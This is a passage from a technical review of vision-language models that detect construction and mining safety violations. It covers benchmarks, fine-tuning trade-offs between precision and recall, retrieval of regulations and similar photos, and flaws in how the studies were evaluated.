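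Photographs from real inspections are harder. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from more than 100,000 inspection records collected at over 50 construction locations between July and November 2025. Software picked out varied images that confused a small model, and experts labelled them. In one task, a model must choose the main hazard in an image from four similar-looking options, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA v1.5 7B scored 25.3%, GPT-4o 34.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 55.8%. Newer models are clearly better than those of Chen and Zou's generation, but even the best chose the wrong hazard 44% of the time on these deliberately difficult images.

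Wrong labels explain only part of this. Cui and colleagues rechecked 60 difficult images, mostly ones that several strong models had got wrong, and kept the original label for 78.3% of them.

Models have also continued to over-report. Cui and colleagues found that models often reported hazards in scenes experts had labelled safe. In a second task, models described hazards in their own words. Kimi K2.5 had the best overall score but failed badly on 304 of 1,114 images. In 52.0% of those failures, it described a plausible hazard that did not meet the experts' criteria, and another 30.9% were false alarms in safe scenes.

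## AVA-VLM: distant workers and low-resolution images

The general models in Chen and Zou's tests reported far too many violations. Fine-tuning can cause the opposite problem, where a model rarely reports violations but is nearly always right when it does. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues, from two universities and the South Korean company SmartInside AI, described AVA-VLM (Adaptive Visual Attention-Vision Language Model), which is meant to find more of the missed violations, especially among distant workers, while processing less of each image. It starts with a low-resolution copy of the photograph. If a worker is too small to judge, it requests that part of the original at full resolution before it answers.

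### How fine-tuning led to missed violations

The team built AVA-VLM on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on the PPE rule of ConstructionSite 10k. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL reported none of the 303 violations in the test images. The prompt may partly explain this result. When Sahraoui asked an older and smaller Qwen model a short yes-or-no question, it found about two-thirds of the violations in a sample of only 100 images.

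Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL in the usual way, on photographs, questions and final answers. This baseline had a precision of 94.4% but a recall of only 16.8%. Those figures are consistent with the model reporting 54 violations, 51 of them correctly, and missing 252. For photographs taken from far away, recall was 8.7%.

The training data help explain this, since only 527 of the 5,341 images for this task, about 10%, show a violation. If there is a 30% chance that a blurred figure's head is bare, "no violation" is still more likely to be correct, and the baseline cannot answer that the image is unclear. If it answers "no violation" for 100 such figures, it misses about 30 bare heads.

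With an object detector, a developer could lower the alert threshold to catch some of the missed violations. A developer could do something similar with a VLM by using the probability it assigns to each answer, but Kim and colleagues score only the written answers.

### What an image costs in visual tokens

A VLM converts each image into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that its language part processes along with the words. In the model described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), software resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. The visual encoder then divides it into patches 14 pixels wide, and the model merges every four neighbouring patches into one token covering 28 by 28 pixels. A photograph of 1,200 by 900 pixels makes 43 × 32 = 1,376 tokens, while a copy with half the width and height makes 21 × 16 = 336.

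Visual tokens can outnumber other tokens 20 to 1 (Lin, Liu and colleagues, *AdaptVision*, 2025), so reducing them saves much of the computing. This still applies to newer models. An 896-by-896-pixel image uses 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL (*VTCBench*, 2025), but larger images use more in both.

Shrinking the image also removes detail. In the original image, a head 12 pixels wide covers less than half the width of one token, and halving the image's width leaves the head only 6 pixels wide. The token that represents the head also represents whatever is around it.

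### From reduced image to answer

AVA-VLM applies to building sites a design that Lin and colleagues developed for general questions about images. An earlier system, *VisionThink* (2025), requested the whole image at higher resolution when the reduced one was not enough. AVA-VLM requests only a part:

1. Software halves the photograph's width and height, which cuts the visual tokens to about a quarter.
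2. The model receives the reduced image and the PPE rule. It writes a short piece of reasoning, followed by either an answer or the coordinates of a region to inspect.
3. If it has answered, the process ends.
4. If it has requested a region, software doubles the coordinates and cuts that region out of the original photograph.
5. The model receives the crop together with the reduced image and its own request. It then writes its final answer and, if it reports a violation, draws a box around the workers involved.

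One test photograph shows a bareheaded worker beside a red dump truck. The baseline detected the violation in the full-size image, which used 1,247 visual tokens, but missed it in the reduced one. AVA-VLM started from the reduced image, selected a region 160 pixels wide and 180 high, and correctly identified the missing hard hat. Kim and colleagues count 294 tokens for the reduced image and 6 for the crop. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, the crop should need about 36, but the total would still be about a quarter of the tokens used for the full-size image.

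### Training data and the two training targets

The benchmark's labels show which workers break the PPE rule, but not whether a model needs a closer look to judge them. Kim and colleagues decided this with a set of rules. They never cropped photographs taken at short distance. For a violation at medium or long distance, they started with one box around all the workers involved. If the box took up a small enough share of the image, they enlarged it slightly and used it as the crop.

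Compliant images have no such box, so a separate YOLO detector looked for small workers to crop. Without crops of compliant workers, every crop in the training data would show a violation, and the model could learn to report one whenever it zoomed in. GPT-4o then wrote the reasoning for each example, with instructions to keep the final answer the same as the human label.

About 20% of the training and validation examples for finding violations and locating objects include a crop (5,657 of 27,823). The team reports 16.2%, apparently because it also counts scene descriptions, which never include a crop.

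The crop rules have two weaknesses. If two bareheaded workers stand at opposite ends of a photograph, the box around both covers most of the image, so the example has no crop even if each worker is tiny. AVA-VLM might also learn to associate certain kinds of crop with a violation, because crops in violation images closely surround the offenders, while those in compliant images surround whatever workers the detector found.

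For fine-tuning, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An example with a crop has two training targets:

- The request: given the full-size image and the question, the model must write the reasoning and coordinates that ask for the right region.
- The answer: given the correct crop as well, it must write the final reasoning and answer.

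An example without a crop has only the answer as its target. For each target, training reduces this loss:

Loss = −Σ log *p*(next word | images and all earlier text)

The sum includes every word (strictly, every text token) that the model has to write. The loss for a word is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. For an example with a crop, the total loss is the request loss plus the answer loss.

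During training, the answer always follows the correct crop, even if the model would have requested a different one, so a bad crop can't disrupt the training of the answer. In use, the model has to rely on the crops it requests, and it has not been trained to answer from one that cuts off a head or shows the wrong worker.

### Results at three image sizes

Kim and colleagues tested both systems on full-size images and on two reduced sizes. Their main results use images they call "1/4 downsampled", which have half the original width and height and so a quarter of the pixels. These are labeled "half-size" in the table. Quarter-size images have a quarter of the original width and height. The last column is calculated from the reported recall.

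| First image | System | Visual tokens | Precision | Recall | Violation F1 | Overall F1 | Violations missed (of 303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | Baseline | 100% | 94.4% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 62.0% | 252 |
| Full-size | AVA-VLM | 106% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 68.8% | 82.7% | 107 |
| Half-size | Baseline | 25% | 87.1% | 8.9% | 16.2% | 55.6% | 276 |
| Half-size | AVA-VLM | 30.6% | 68.5% | 45.2% | 54.5% | 75.1% | 166 |
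| Quarter-size | Baseline | 6.4% | 83.3% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 52.0% | 288 |
| Quarter-size | AVA-VLM | 12.7% | 45.7% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 64.5% | 217 |

With half-size images, AVA-VLM found 137 violations, compared with 51 for the baseline on full-size images, and used less than a third of the visual tokens. It still missed more than half the violations. Starting from full-size images, AVA-VLM found 59 more but used about three and a half times as many visual tokens as it did with half-size images. This raised its recall to 64.7%, close to the 66.6% reported for the students who took the same test, though the students' precision was much higher.

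The overall F1 of 75.1% obscures the 166 missed violations because half its weight goes to the F1 for compliant images. That score stays between 94.0% and 96.6% in every row, so it adds about 47 or 48 points to the average even when a model finds almost no violations. With half-size instead of full-size images, AVA-VLM misses 55% more violations, but its overall F1 falls by only 7.6 points. A site manager would learn more from the recall and the number of false alarms.

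AVA-VLM also raises many more false alarms than the baseline. Suppose a site collects 10,000 images, 100 of which show a violation, and the error rates from the test stay the same. The baseline would find about 17 violations and raise 11 false alarms. With half-size images, AVA-VLM would find about 45 violations and raise 241 false alarms. With full-size images, it would find about 65 and raise 271. The baseline's false-alarm estimate is rough because it is based on only three false alarms in the test. Even so, a supervisor using AVA-VLM would have to check several times as many images to find the extra violations.

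### Distant workers and a sample of 23

In one sentence, the paper's abstract reports an overall F1 of 75.1% with 30.6% of the baseline's visual tokens and an F1 of 63.6% for long-distance violations. The overall score comes from half-size images, while the long-distance score comes from full-size images and uses 109% of the baseline's tokens. Kim and colleagues do not break down the half-size results by distance, so they do not show that half-size images work for distant workers.

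The next table covers only full-size images. The counts are inferred from the paper's percentages. The recall figures fit 150 violations at short distance, 130 at medium and 23 at long, which add up to the known total of 303.

| Distance | Violations | Found by baseline | Found by AVA-VLM | AVA-VLM precision | AVA-VLM visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 30 (20.0%) | 98 (65.3%) | 73.1% | 103% |
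| Medium | 130 | 19 (14.6%) | 84 (64.6%) | 75.0% | 109% |
| Long | 23 | 2 (8.7%) | 14 (60.9%) | 66.7% | 109% |

The F1 scores support the inference. If AVA-VLM made 21 long-distance reports and 14 were correct, its F1 would be 63.6%, as published. If the baseline made two reports and both were correct, its F1 would be the published 16.0%.

The sample is small, but it is enough to show that AVA-VLM did better than the baseline on these images. Both systems processed the same 23 violations, and AVA-VLM found 12 more than the baseline. Even if AVA-VLM missed both of the violations that the baseline found, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

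The sample cannot show how large the improvement would be elsewhere. AVA-VLM's true recall at long distance could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%, and the baseline's from 1% to 28%. One more violation found or missed changes recall by more than four percentage points. AVA-VLM's recall is similar in all three rows, but it would be premature to conclude that distance hardly affects it. The uncertainty is greater if several of the 23 photographs show the same site.

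With half-size images, AVA-VLM might find about 10 of the 23 if its recall for distant workers fell by the same proportion as its overall recall. It would probably find fewer, because distant workers already appear in the least detail.

### How much the crop contributes

Cropping cannot explain all of the improvement. At short distance, recall rose from 20.0% to 65.3%, even though AVA-VLM rarely requested a crop there. Learning to write out reasoning before answering probably accounts for much of this gain.

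The model has already received every pixel in a full-size image, so a crop from it adds no detail, even of a distant worker, unless software enlarges the crop. The crop may still help by separating the worker from the surrounding clutter. It restores lost detail only when the first image was shrunk.

A third version of Qwen2.5-VL gives some indication of what cropping adds. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned this version too, and gave it an example photograph with written reasoning before each question. Like AVA-VLM, it reasons before answering, but it cannot request a crop. On full-size images, its recall was 58.0% at short distance, 48.5% at medium and 34.8% at long. AVA-VLM's lead was 7 percentage points at short distance, 16 at medium and 26 at long, as one would expect if crops help most with distant workers. But the long-distance gap could be chance, because AVA-VLM found only 14 violations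 and the other model found 8.

With half-size images, AVA-VLM found 137 violations and the version with an example found 136, but AVA-VLM raised fewer false alarms, 63 compared with 163. It also used fewer visual tokens, 30.6% compared with 47.4%. A more direct test would be to run AVA-VLM on the same images with cropping switched off.

Cropping did little to improve general object location. AVA-VLM requested a crop for only 6.4% of questions about excavators, steel bars and workers in white hard hats. With half-size images, its average IoU was 60.3%, compared with the baseline's 60.0% at that size and 68.1% on full-size images.

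### Why very small images lead to fewer crop requests

AVA-VLM requests fewer crops as the first image gets smaller, the opposite of what one would expect. For PPE questions, it requested a crop in 35.8% of cases with full-size images, 30.0% with half-size and 20.0% with quarter-size. Kim and colleagues give 18.0% for half-size images in another passage. If that figure is right, the rate rises slightly from half-size to quarter-size, but both are still far below the full-size rate.

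The system can request a crop only if the first image contains some sign that a region needs checking. Suppose a distant worker is 24 pixels wide and 60 high in the original. In the quarter-size image, the worker is 6 pixels wide and 15 high, which is smaller than the area covered by a single visual token. If the model does not detect a person there, it reports no violation without requesting a crop from the full-resolution original.

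The system's training may make this worse. The crop rules depend on the share of the image a worker takes up, which does not change when the whole image shrinks, and all the training images were full-size. A worker just large enough to need no crop during training may be impossible to judge at half size, but the model has learned to answer without cropping in such cases.

In *Look Where It Matters*, Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) tried another way of teaching a model when to request a crop. They compared a model's answers at low and high resolution and used the differences to label which questions needed a crop. Across six general benchmarks, their system matched full-resolution accuracy with 36% of the visual tokens. The same method could identify site photographs in which a violation is no longer visible at half size.

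Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each question and earns a reward for good ones. A correct answer loses 0.1 points if the model used a crop, which discourages needless crops. If fewer than 20% of the correct attempts at a question were made without a crop, those answers were probably lucky guesses, so they also lose 0.1 points and earn no more than correct answers that used one.

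None of these methods can find a worker who is no longer visible in the first image. For very wide views, it may be safer to start with a larger image, or divide the original into sections and check each one. Both options lose some of the efficiency gained by starting with a low-resolution image.

### Running time and other rules

AVA-VLM uses 30.6% of the visual tokens, but its processing time may not fall by the same proportion because it writes out its reasoning and a crop request adds a second round of processing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text can offset some of the savings, especially on small computers at the site. They suggest training the model to write less.

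AVA-VLM is also limited by having learned only the PPE rule. The team left out the rules on harnesses, edge protection and excavators because the benchmark has fewer than 200 violations of each. The same training method could cover them, but it would need more labeled examples. AVA-VLM can read a written rule, but in this form it is still a per-rule model, and the tests do not show whether it could apply a rule outside its training data.

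## Supplying a model with regulations, similar images and detected objects

Fine-tuning taught AVA-VLM only one rule. Developers can instead leave a model's weights unchanged and add information to its prompt, such as the text of regulations, labels from similar photographs, or a list of the workers and machines in view. Looking up this material, called retrieval, could let a site add a rule by adding a document, but the model then depends on an earlier step that can go wrong.

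In *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (2026), Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues built a system that looks up both photographs and regulations. They tested it with parts removed.

### One photograph, from search to report

One of their test photographs shows a worker in a trench near a working excavator. The system processes it like this:

1. An image encoder called CLIP turns the photograph into 512 numbers that summarise its content.
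2. Software compares these numbers with those of 1,040 stored site photographs and picks the five closest matches. Each stored photograph has labels that describe its hazards and the visible signs of them.
3. GPT-4V receives the new photograph, the labels of the five matches and a list of ten hazard types. It seems to receive only the text of those labels, not the five pictures. It may confirm a hazard only if it finds an unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a failure of organisation or safety controls.
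4. If it confirms nothing, the process stops. Otherwise, software searches a database of regulations from two jurisdictions and returns three candidates for each hazard.
5. A language model writes a report with the hazards, the evidence, the candidate regulations and suggested corrections.

For the trench, the system confirmed a fall or collapse hazard, based on the worker's position, the unstable walls and the lack of a protective system. It also confirmed that the excavator could strike the worker. Without the added material, GPT-4V had listed the excavator, the worker in the excavation, falling soil and unprotected edges. That list covers much the same dangers, though a reviewer called it generic.

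The whole process takes 3.6 seconds per image on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for GPT-4V alone.

### What each part contributes

The test set has 260 photographs with 421 labelled hazards. Orooje and colleagues count a false report as a hallucination if the photograph shows none of the signs required for that hazard. The last column gives hallucinations as a share of all reported hazards.

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Hallucinations |
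|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, open question | 0.451 | 0.658 | 0.535 | 55.0% |
| Structured prompt | 0.612 | 0.703 | 0.654 | 34.2% |
| Majority of five answers | 0.674 | 0.724 | 0.698 | 27.8% |
| Check of the first answer | 0.758 | 0.706 | 0.731 | 18.5% |
| Regulations supplied first | 0.721 | 0.746 | 0.733 | 24.1% |
| Similar photographs only | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 4.3% |
| Three-condition rule only | 0.902 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 8.1% |
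| Similar photographs and rule | 0.987 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 1.0% |
| Full system, with regulations and report | 0.939 | 0.896 | 0.917 | 6.1% |

These figures imply that GPT-4V alone made about 614 reports, 337 of them false, while the full system made about 402, 25 of them false.

The full system has a slightly lower F1 than the version without regulations, which made only about five false reports. Orooje and colleagues explain that the report writer sometimes adds hazards that GPT-4V never confirmed. The difference could be chance, but the added hazards look easy to prevent. Software could copy the confirmed hazards into the report and let the language model write only the explanations.

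Similar photographs help most, perhaps partly because their labels show GPT-4V what the annotators regard as a hazard and how they describe it. The open question did not list the ten types of hazard that counted. The stored and test photographs also come from the same three public sources. Orooje and colleagues kept scenes from appearing in both sets and removed five overlapping test images, so the system could not simply copy answers. But it may have learned labelling habits that another company's inspectors do not share.

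Orooje and colleagues count a search as successful if at least one of the five matches has the right type of hazard. The search succeeded for 89.8% of the test hazards, but random choice could achieve up to about 69% because falls and other common hazards appear in so many stored photographs. With only one photograph, the search succeeded for 68.5% of hazards, against about 31% for random choice. The search clearly works, but the test does not show how much of the improvement in F1 depends on it. A useful comparison would be to give GPT-4V the labels of five random stored photographs.

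The benefit extends beyond GPT-4V. LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, reached an F1 of 0.861 with the full system, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 0.621 without it. The test photographs contain an average of 1.6 hazards each, so none of these scores would apply directly to a live camera.

Adding the three-condition rule to the similar photographs raised precision without lowering recall. This is surprising because some real hazards should not meet all three conditions. An unguarded floor opening with nobody nearby involves no unsafe behaviour, and poor supervision is rarely visible in a photograph. The conditions may overlap enough to make the rule easier to satisfy. In Orooje and colleagues' fall example, a missing guardrail is the unsafe condition and an absent safety barrier is the control failure, so one gap at the edge can count as both.

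The system may also apply the rule loosely. For one photograph, it reported a fall hazard from a scaffold but added "no unsafe worker behaviour observed", although under the rule it should have reported nothing.

### When the similar photographs are misleading

For 43 of the 421 hazards, none of the five matches had the right type of hazard. In these cases F1 was 0.744 and hallucinations made up 26.3% of reports, compared with 0.937 and 3.8% when the search succeeded. If reports were divided between the two groups in the same proportion as hazards, failed searches accounted for more than 40% of all hallucinations.

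Similar images are especially likely to mislead the model about electrical hazards, because the stored photographs include only 13 examples of electrocution hazards, while the test set has 49. A photograph of an exposed cable may therefore retrieve pictures of cluttered floors, whose labels make GPT-4V more likely to report a trip hazard.

A match can also show the right type of hazard and still mislead the model. Suppose a new photograph shows a scaffold with a guardrail blurred by motion, and all five matches show scaffolds without guardrails. GPT-4V may use the matches' labels to fill in what it cannot make out, and wrongly report a missing rail. Orooje and colleagues attribute about a third of the full system's false reports to this kind of influence.

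Retrieving 20 photographs instead of five raises the search success rate from 89.8% to 97.1%, but it also adds weaker matches, and false reports rise from about 25 to about 36. The labels of retrieved photographs account for about half of the false reports. Adding examples of rare hazards would probably help more than retrieving more photographs.

Errors in the search for regulations could lead a supervisor to fix a real danger but cite the wrong rule. Two safety professionals rated 91.4% of the retrieved provisions as relevant or partly relevant. If errors are independent, about 24% of confirmed hazards come with at least one irrelevant provision among the three retrieved. The most common error was a provision from the right area of safety that did not fit the specific situation. The search uses only the type of hazard and the jurisdiction, so it may return the same provisions for an unstable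 ladder as for an open roof edge.

### Selecting clauses before judging a scene

Orooje and colleagues look up regulations only after confirming a hazard, whereas Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) select them first in *MonitorVLM*. They built their system for surface and underground mining, with 40 rules covering helmets, harnesses, mobile phones, passengers on forklifts and other matters. Some of these rules would apply equally to building sites. A rule such as the ban on operating machinery under the influence of alcohol or drugs is nearly impossible to check on video.

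MonitorVLM takes one frame a second. A small network called the clause filter combines numerical representations of the frame and of each of 40 rules to estimate the probability that the rule is relevant. The five rules with the highest probabilities go to a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which checks whether anyone is breaking them. Another component, the behaviour magnifier, finds workers, doubles the size of their part of the image and sharpens it.

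| Clauses passed on | Precision | Recall | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 29.3% | 17.46 s |
| 3 | 75.6% | 70.6% | 17.51 s |
| 5 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 17.59 s |
| 10 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 18.03 s |
| All 40 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 20.35 s |

Using a filter to choose five clauses saves 2.76 seconds, or 13.56%, on eight high-end graphics cards. The filter matters more with a longer rulebook, because without it, processing 400 clauses takes nearly six times as long as processing 40. That test measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether the system could apply the 360 additional rules.

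If the filter leaves out the clause that someone is breaking, the model cannot report that violation correctly and may report a different one. With only one clause, precision fell almost as far as recall, which suggests that the model often reported a violation of whatever clause it received. With five clauses, the filter included the clause for every labelled violation in the test, but a scene with violations of six clauses would exceed the limit.

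Fine-tuning alone raised precision by 22.01%, recall by 34.22% and F1 by 28.37%. These are relative gains, although Wu and colleagues describe them as absolute. The next table shows the scores.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, not fine-tuned | 73.3% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 89.5% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with clause filter | 90.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
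| Fine-tuned, with filter and magnifier | 93.1% | 89.6% | 91.3% |

Fine-tuning added 16.1 percentage points to precision and 20.9 to recall. The magnifier added another 3.1 and 7.1, respectively. If its detector misses a distant worker, that worker isn't enlarged and the magnifier doesn't help. Sharpening may also add false detail, such as turning a blurred hairline into something like the rim of a helmet.

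All these scores are probably too high. Wu and colleagues took 3,000 samples from ten mines, made altered copies and versions with added object labels, and only then set aside 20% of the combined 9,000 samples for testing. If they split the samples at random and each original had three versions, about 96% of test samples had another version of the same images in the training set. The model could therefore score well by recognising scenes from flipped or darkened copies in its training data.

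### Irrelevant clauses and incomplete descriptions

To select clauses, Guo and colleagues first turn the photograph into text. Their model describes the general scene, then the activities and objects, and finally details such as tools and workers' actions. Software uses this description to search 98 Hong Kong safety rules, both by meaning and by exact words, and passes ten to the model for judgement.

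In a test on 150 images, Guo and colleagues found that adding the exact-word search raised retrieval accuracy, the share of retrieved rules that were relevant, from 53.69% to 75.67%. This measure does not account for relevant rules that the search missed.

An incomplete description can cause that kind of miss. In one example, a general prompt produced a description of welding that left out the wet floor. Nothing in that text would lead a search to return a rule about welding in wet conditions, even though the water is visible in the picture. The three-stage description did mention the wet floor. The picture came from an image generator, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens on real sites.

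Irrelevant rules may also cause the model to make mistakes. In one case with six relevant rules out of ten, the model made three wrong judgements, while in another with eight relevant rules it made none. Across the test, it judged more rules correctly when more of the retrieved rules were relevant. The irrelevant rules could be the cause, but a cluttered photograph might also make the search and the judgement harder. Testing the model on the same photographs with and without irrelevant rules would show whether those rules affect its accuracy.

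Guo and colleagues suggest judging each rule separately. That would stop one clause from interfering with another, but it multiplies the number of model calls, and in Chen and Zou's test it hardly helped LLaVA.

### Assistants that use an ontology

An ontology is a structured description of the things in a field and the relations between them. For construction safety, it could record that a mobile platform is a type of working platform and specify the safeguards it needs. Orooje and colleagues list one system from Hong Kong that uses an ontology in its prompts and also fine-tunes the model.

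In *A Domain Knowledge-Enhanced Large Vision-Language Model for Construction Site Safety Monitoring*, members of the same research group (Chan, Guo and colleagues) describe a closely related assistant for work at height. They trained an open model in two stages, first to describe and locate construction objects and then to judge compliance with specific rules. At a sewage works, the assistant checks a frame every ten seconds and alerts safety officers, who can also ask it questions about an image.

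Its rules differ by type of platform, so identifying the object correctly matters. Workers on a powered elevating platform must anchor a harness, while those on a light-duty platform must face it and keep three points of contact when climbing. An assistant that mistakes one platform for the other may apply the wrong rule, even if it follows that rule correctly. An ontology does not prevent this error, because it links rules to whatever object the model has named.

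Chan and colleagues report accuracy of around 90% on these rules. They scored each rule separately, so if most test images showed compliance with most rules, a model could reach high accuracy while missing many violations. Their 1,500 images, 600 of them for testing, include altered copies. Unless they kept all versions of each photograph in the same set, some test images had near-duplicates in the training set.

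### Giving a small model a list of workers and machines

Small VLMs can run on a computer at the site, but they make many mistakes in crowded scenes. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues tried to reduce these mistakes in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (April 2026) by adding a YOLO detector trained to find workers and ten types of machine. Software turns each detection into a line of text with a name, a category and the centre of its bounding box, such as "worker w1" at 0.558 across and 0.518 down. The VLM receives this list, the whole image and descriptions of four types of hazard.

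They tested six models on 1,833 images, and F1 improved for all of them, by between 8.4 and 16.1 percentage points. The best was Gemma-3 4B, from Google:

| Gemma-3 4B | Precision | Recall | F1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 24.5% | 57.0% | 34.5% | 0.43 |
| Image and detected objects | 60.1% | 43.7% | 50.6% | 0.42 |

For every 100 real hazards, Gemma alone would find 57 and raise about 176 false alarms. With the list, it would find 44 and raise about 29. A supervisor would have far fewer alerts to check, but 13 more hazards would go unreported.

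The detector adds only 2.5 milliseconds per image. The whole system still needs about 2.4 seconds, because the VLM takes nearly all the time.

The detector misses 12.5% of workers on its own test images. If misses are independent, it finds all the workers in a group of five only about half the time. A missed worker is still in the image, so the VLM can in principle still detect the danger, but the list of detected objects shifts its focus to the other workers. The worker most at risk may also be the hardest to detect, for example someone partly hidden by an excavator's bucket. The study does not show how many of the lost hazards involved missed workers.

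About one in seven of the detector's worker detections is wrong, and a false detection beside a machine could lead to a false alarm. Even a correct list of detected objects can mislead, because it doesn't give their distance from the camera. A worker 30 metres behind an excavator can have nearly the same image coordinates as one standing next to it.

### Checking a first answer

Sriram and colleagues also use a detector, but they add three passes by a VLM after each shift, all using Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. In one pass, they prompt the model to act as a field inspector and give it only the raw video. In another, they prompt it to act as a senior safety officer and give it the video and the detector's results, but not the inspector's notes. In the last pass, the model compares both sets of notes with the detections and some annotated frames, without the raw video, and produces the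 final assessment.

Keeping the notes from the two passes separate prevents one pass from copying the other's mistakes, but their errors are still not independent, because the same model may misread the same shadow twice. If both passes and the detector miss a bare head, the final pass is unlikely to find it.

The final pass can also keep false reports, because it needs a specific reason to reject a violation that only the inspector pass reported. The rules justify this by calling a "clear human observation" sufficient evidence, although both observers are the same language model.

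Two of the rules also conflict. If only the safety-officer pass reports a violation, the final pass should accept it when the detector's confidence is at least 0.60. Under another rule, the final pass should also accept the report if the detector found nothing. A weak detection can therefore count against a violation more than no detection.

There is little evidence that this works. Sriram and colleagues compared the system with a single-pass version on 12 videos of about 30 minutes each, which they had also used during development. The three researchers reviewed every reported violation and agreed on which were real. Precision was about 12% higher with three passes, but they do not give the two scores or say whether 12% means percentage points. They did not measure recall or hide which version had produced each report. They acknowledge most of these limits and leave a proper evaluation for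 later.

Orooje and colleagues tested a simpler check on their 260 photographs, in which GPT-4V reviewed its first answer and removed unsupported hazards. Precision rose from 0.451 to 0.758. Recall also rose, from 0.658 to 0.706, even though the prompt forbade adding hazards and removing them cannot raise recall. Either the model added hazards anyway or the check started from different answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking.

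### When a model drafts the correct answers

All these scores depend on ground truth, and in several studies an AI model wrote the first draft of it. In *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction*, Adil, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-turbo to describe the hazards in 1,100 images. A human expert corrected the descriptions, and the team scored ten other models by how closely their answers matched the corrected descriptions.

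As with Chen and Zou's scene descriptions, this saves work but can favour models that resemble the one that wrote the draft. A reviewer who starts from a plausible list is likely to correct obvious mistakes but overlook some missing hazards. Suppose 100 hazards are visible and the corrected list contains 90 of them. Two models each find 75 of the hazards and report no false ones. One is related to the drafting model and misses the ten hazards left off the list, so all 75 of its answers are on the list. The other finds those ten, so only 65 of its answers are on the list.

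| Model | Real hazards found | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the drafting model | 75 of 100 | 100% | 83% |
| Unrelated | 75 of 100 | 87% | 72% |

Similar wording can add to the advantage, since models from one company may phrase things alike. The 2025 study used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. GPT-4o came first with 0.906 and the smaller GPT-4o mini second with 0.892. When the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade the answers instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first and GPT-4o mini fell to sixth. GPT-4o may have been the best model, and the gap between second and third place was tiny, but each method ranked first either the model behind it or a relative of that model.

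Similarity to a reference text is also a poor measure of safety. For a photograph of a worker handling electrical cables, one model identified the risk of electrocution but missed the other listed hazard, a lack of protective equipment. Its answer still received a BERTScore of 0.91. The reference answer's statement that the worker "may need additional PPE" was itself only a guess, but human reviewers had accepted it as ground truth.

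In the April 2026 study, GPT-4o drafted the labels and one trained annotator corrected them. None of the small models tested came from OpenAI, so none had an obvious advantage from being related to GPT-4o, but the labels could still omit hazards that GPT-4o overlooked.

MonitorVLM is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and another Qwen model, Qwen-VL-Max, drafted the answers that safety experts then corrected. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly below GPT-4o, with an F1 of 66.7% against 68.6%, so there is no sign that sharing a model family with the drafter gave it a large advantage at that stage. Fine-tuning could create one by teaching the model any mistakes that the experts left in both the training and test answers. Having experts label a few hundred test images without seeing the drafts would show how much the scores depend on them.

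## CompliVision and other tests with unfamiliar rules

Retrieval can put a new safety rule into a model's prompt, but this helps only if the model can apply a rule it was not trained on. Few construction benchmarks test this ability. Cui and colleagues, for example, designed SafeBuild-Bench to measure how well models perform on scenes from later dates and other sites, rather than on new rules.

The CompliVision dataset looks more promising because it pairs images with written rules. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected 3,006 stock photographs of building sites, warehouses and road traffic, about 1,000 of each, and matched every photograph with five sets of rules for its setting. Annotators labelled each pair "complied", "violated" or "not applicable". The dataset also includes short explanations that point to the visible evidence.

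The construction rules come from OSHA and cover cranes, fire, ladders, protective equipment and scaffolds. Each set contains two to five rules but has a single label, so "violated" for protective equipment may mean a missing helmet, missing eye protection or an unguarded edge. Ng and colleagues mostly kept the legal wording but removed clauses with "except" or "unless", which makes labelling more consistent but removes much of the difficulty of real rules.

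The labels don't always follow the text either. The fire rules cover smoking and containing sparks, yet annotators marked them as violated whenever protective equipment was missing. A model that applied these rules correctly would therefore be marked wrong when a worker handled fire safely without the equipment.

### How the software chooses what people label

Labelling every pair takes a lot of work, so Ng and colleagues used active learning, in which software picks the examples that people should label next. In each of the three settings, it works like this:

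1. Software takes the first 1,500 of about 4,000 training pairs.
2. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 judges each pair twice. One prompt asks only for a label. The other tells the model to check whether the rule applies, think step by step and state its confidence.
3. If the two answers differ, or the stated confidence is below its usual maximum, a person labels the pair.
4. For the remaining pairs, the model's own answer becomes the label. Software compares each image with groups of images that people have labelled. If the closest group has the same rule and label, the answer's confidence score stays the same or rises. Otherwise it falls.
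5. The team fine-tunes the model on both kinds of label.
6. The improved model judges the next batch, and the process repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

People labelled 1,008 of the first 1,500 construction pairs, 198 of the next 500, 88 of the next 995 and 68 of the last 1,000.

In a variation, people also explained their corrections, and software added to the prompt the explanation for the most similar earlier image. With the same 1,500 construction pairs, this raised macro F1 (the average F1 score across the three labels) from 0.768 to 0.808.

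### What the 65% saving leaves out

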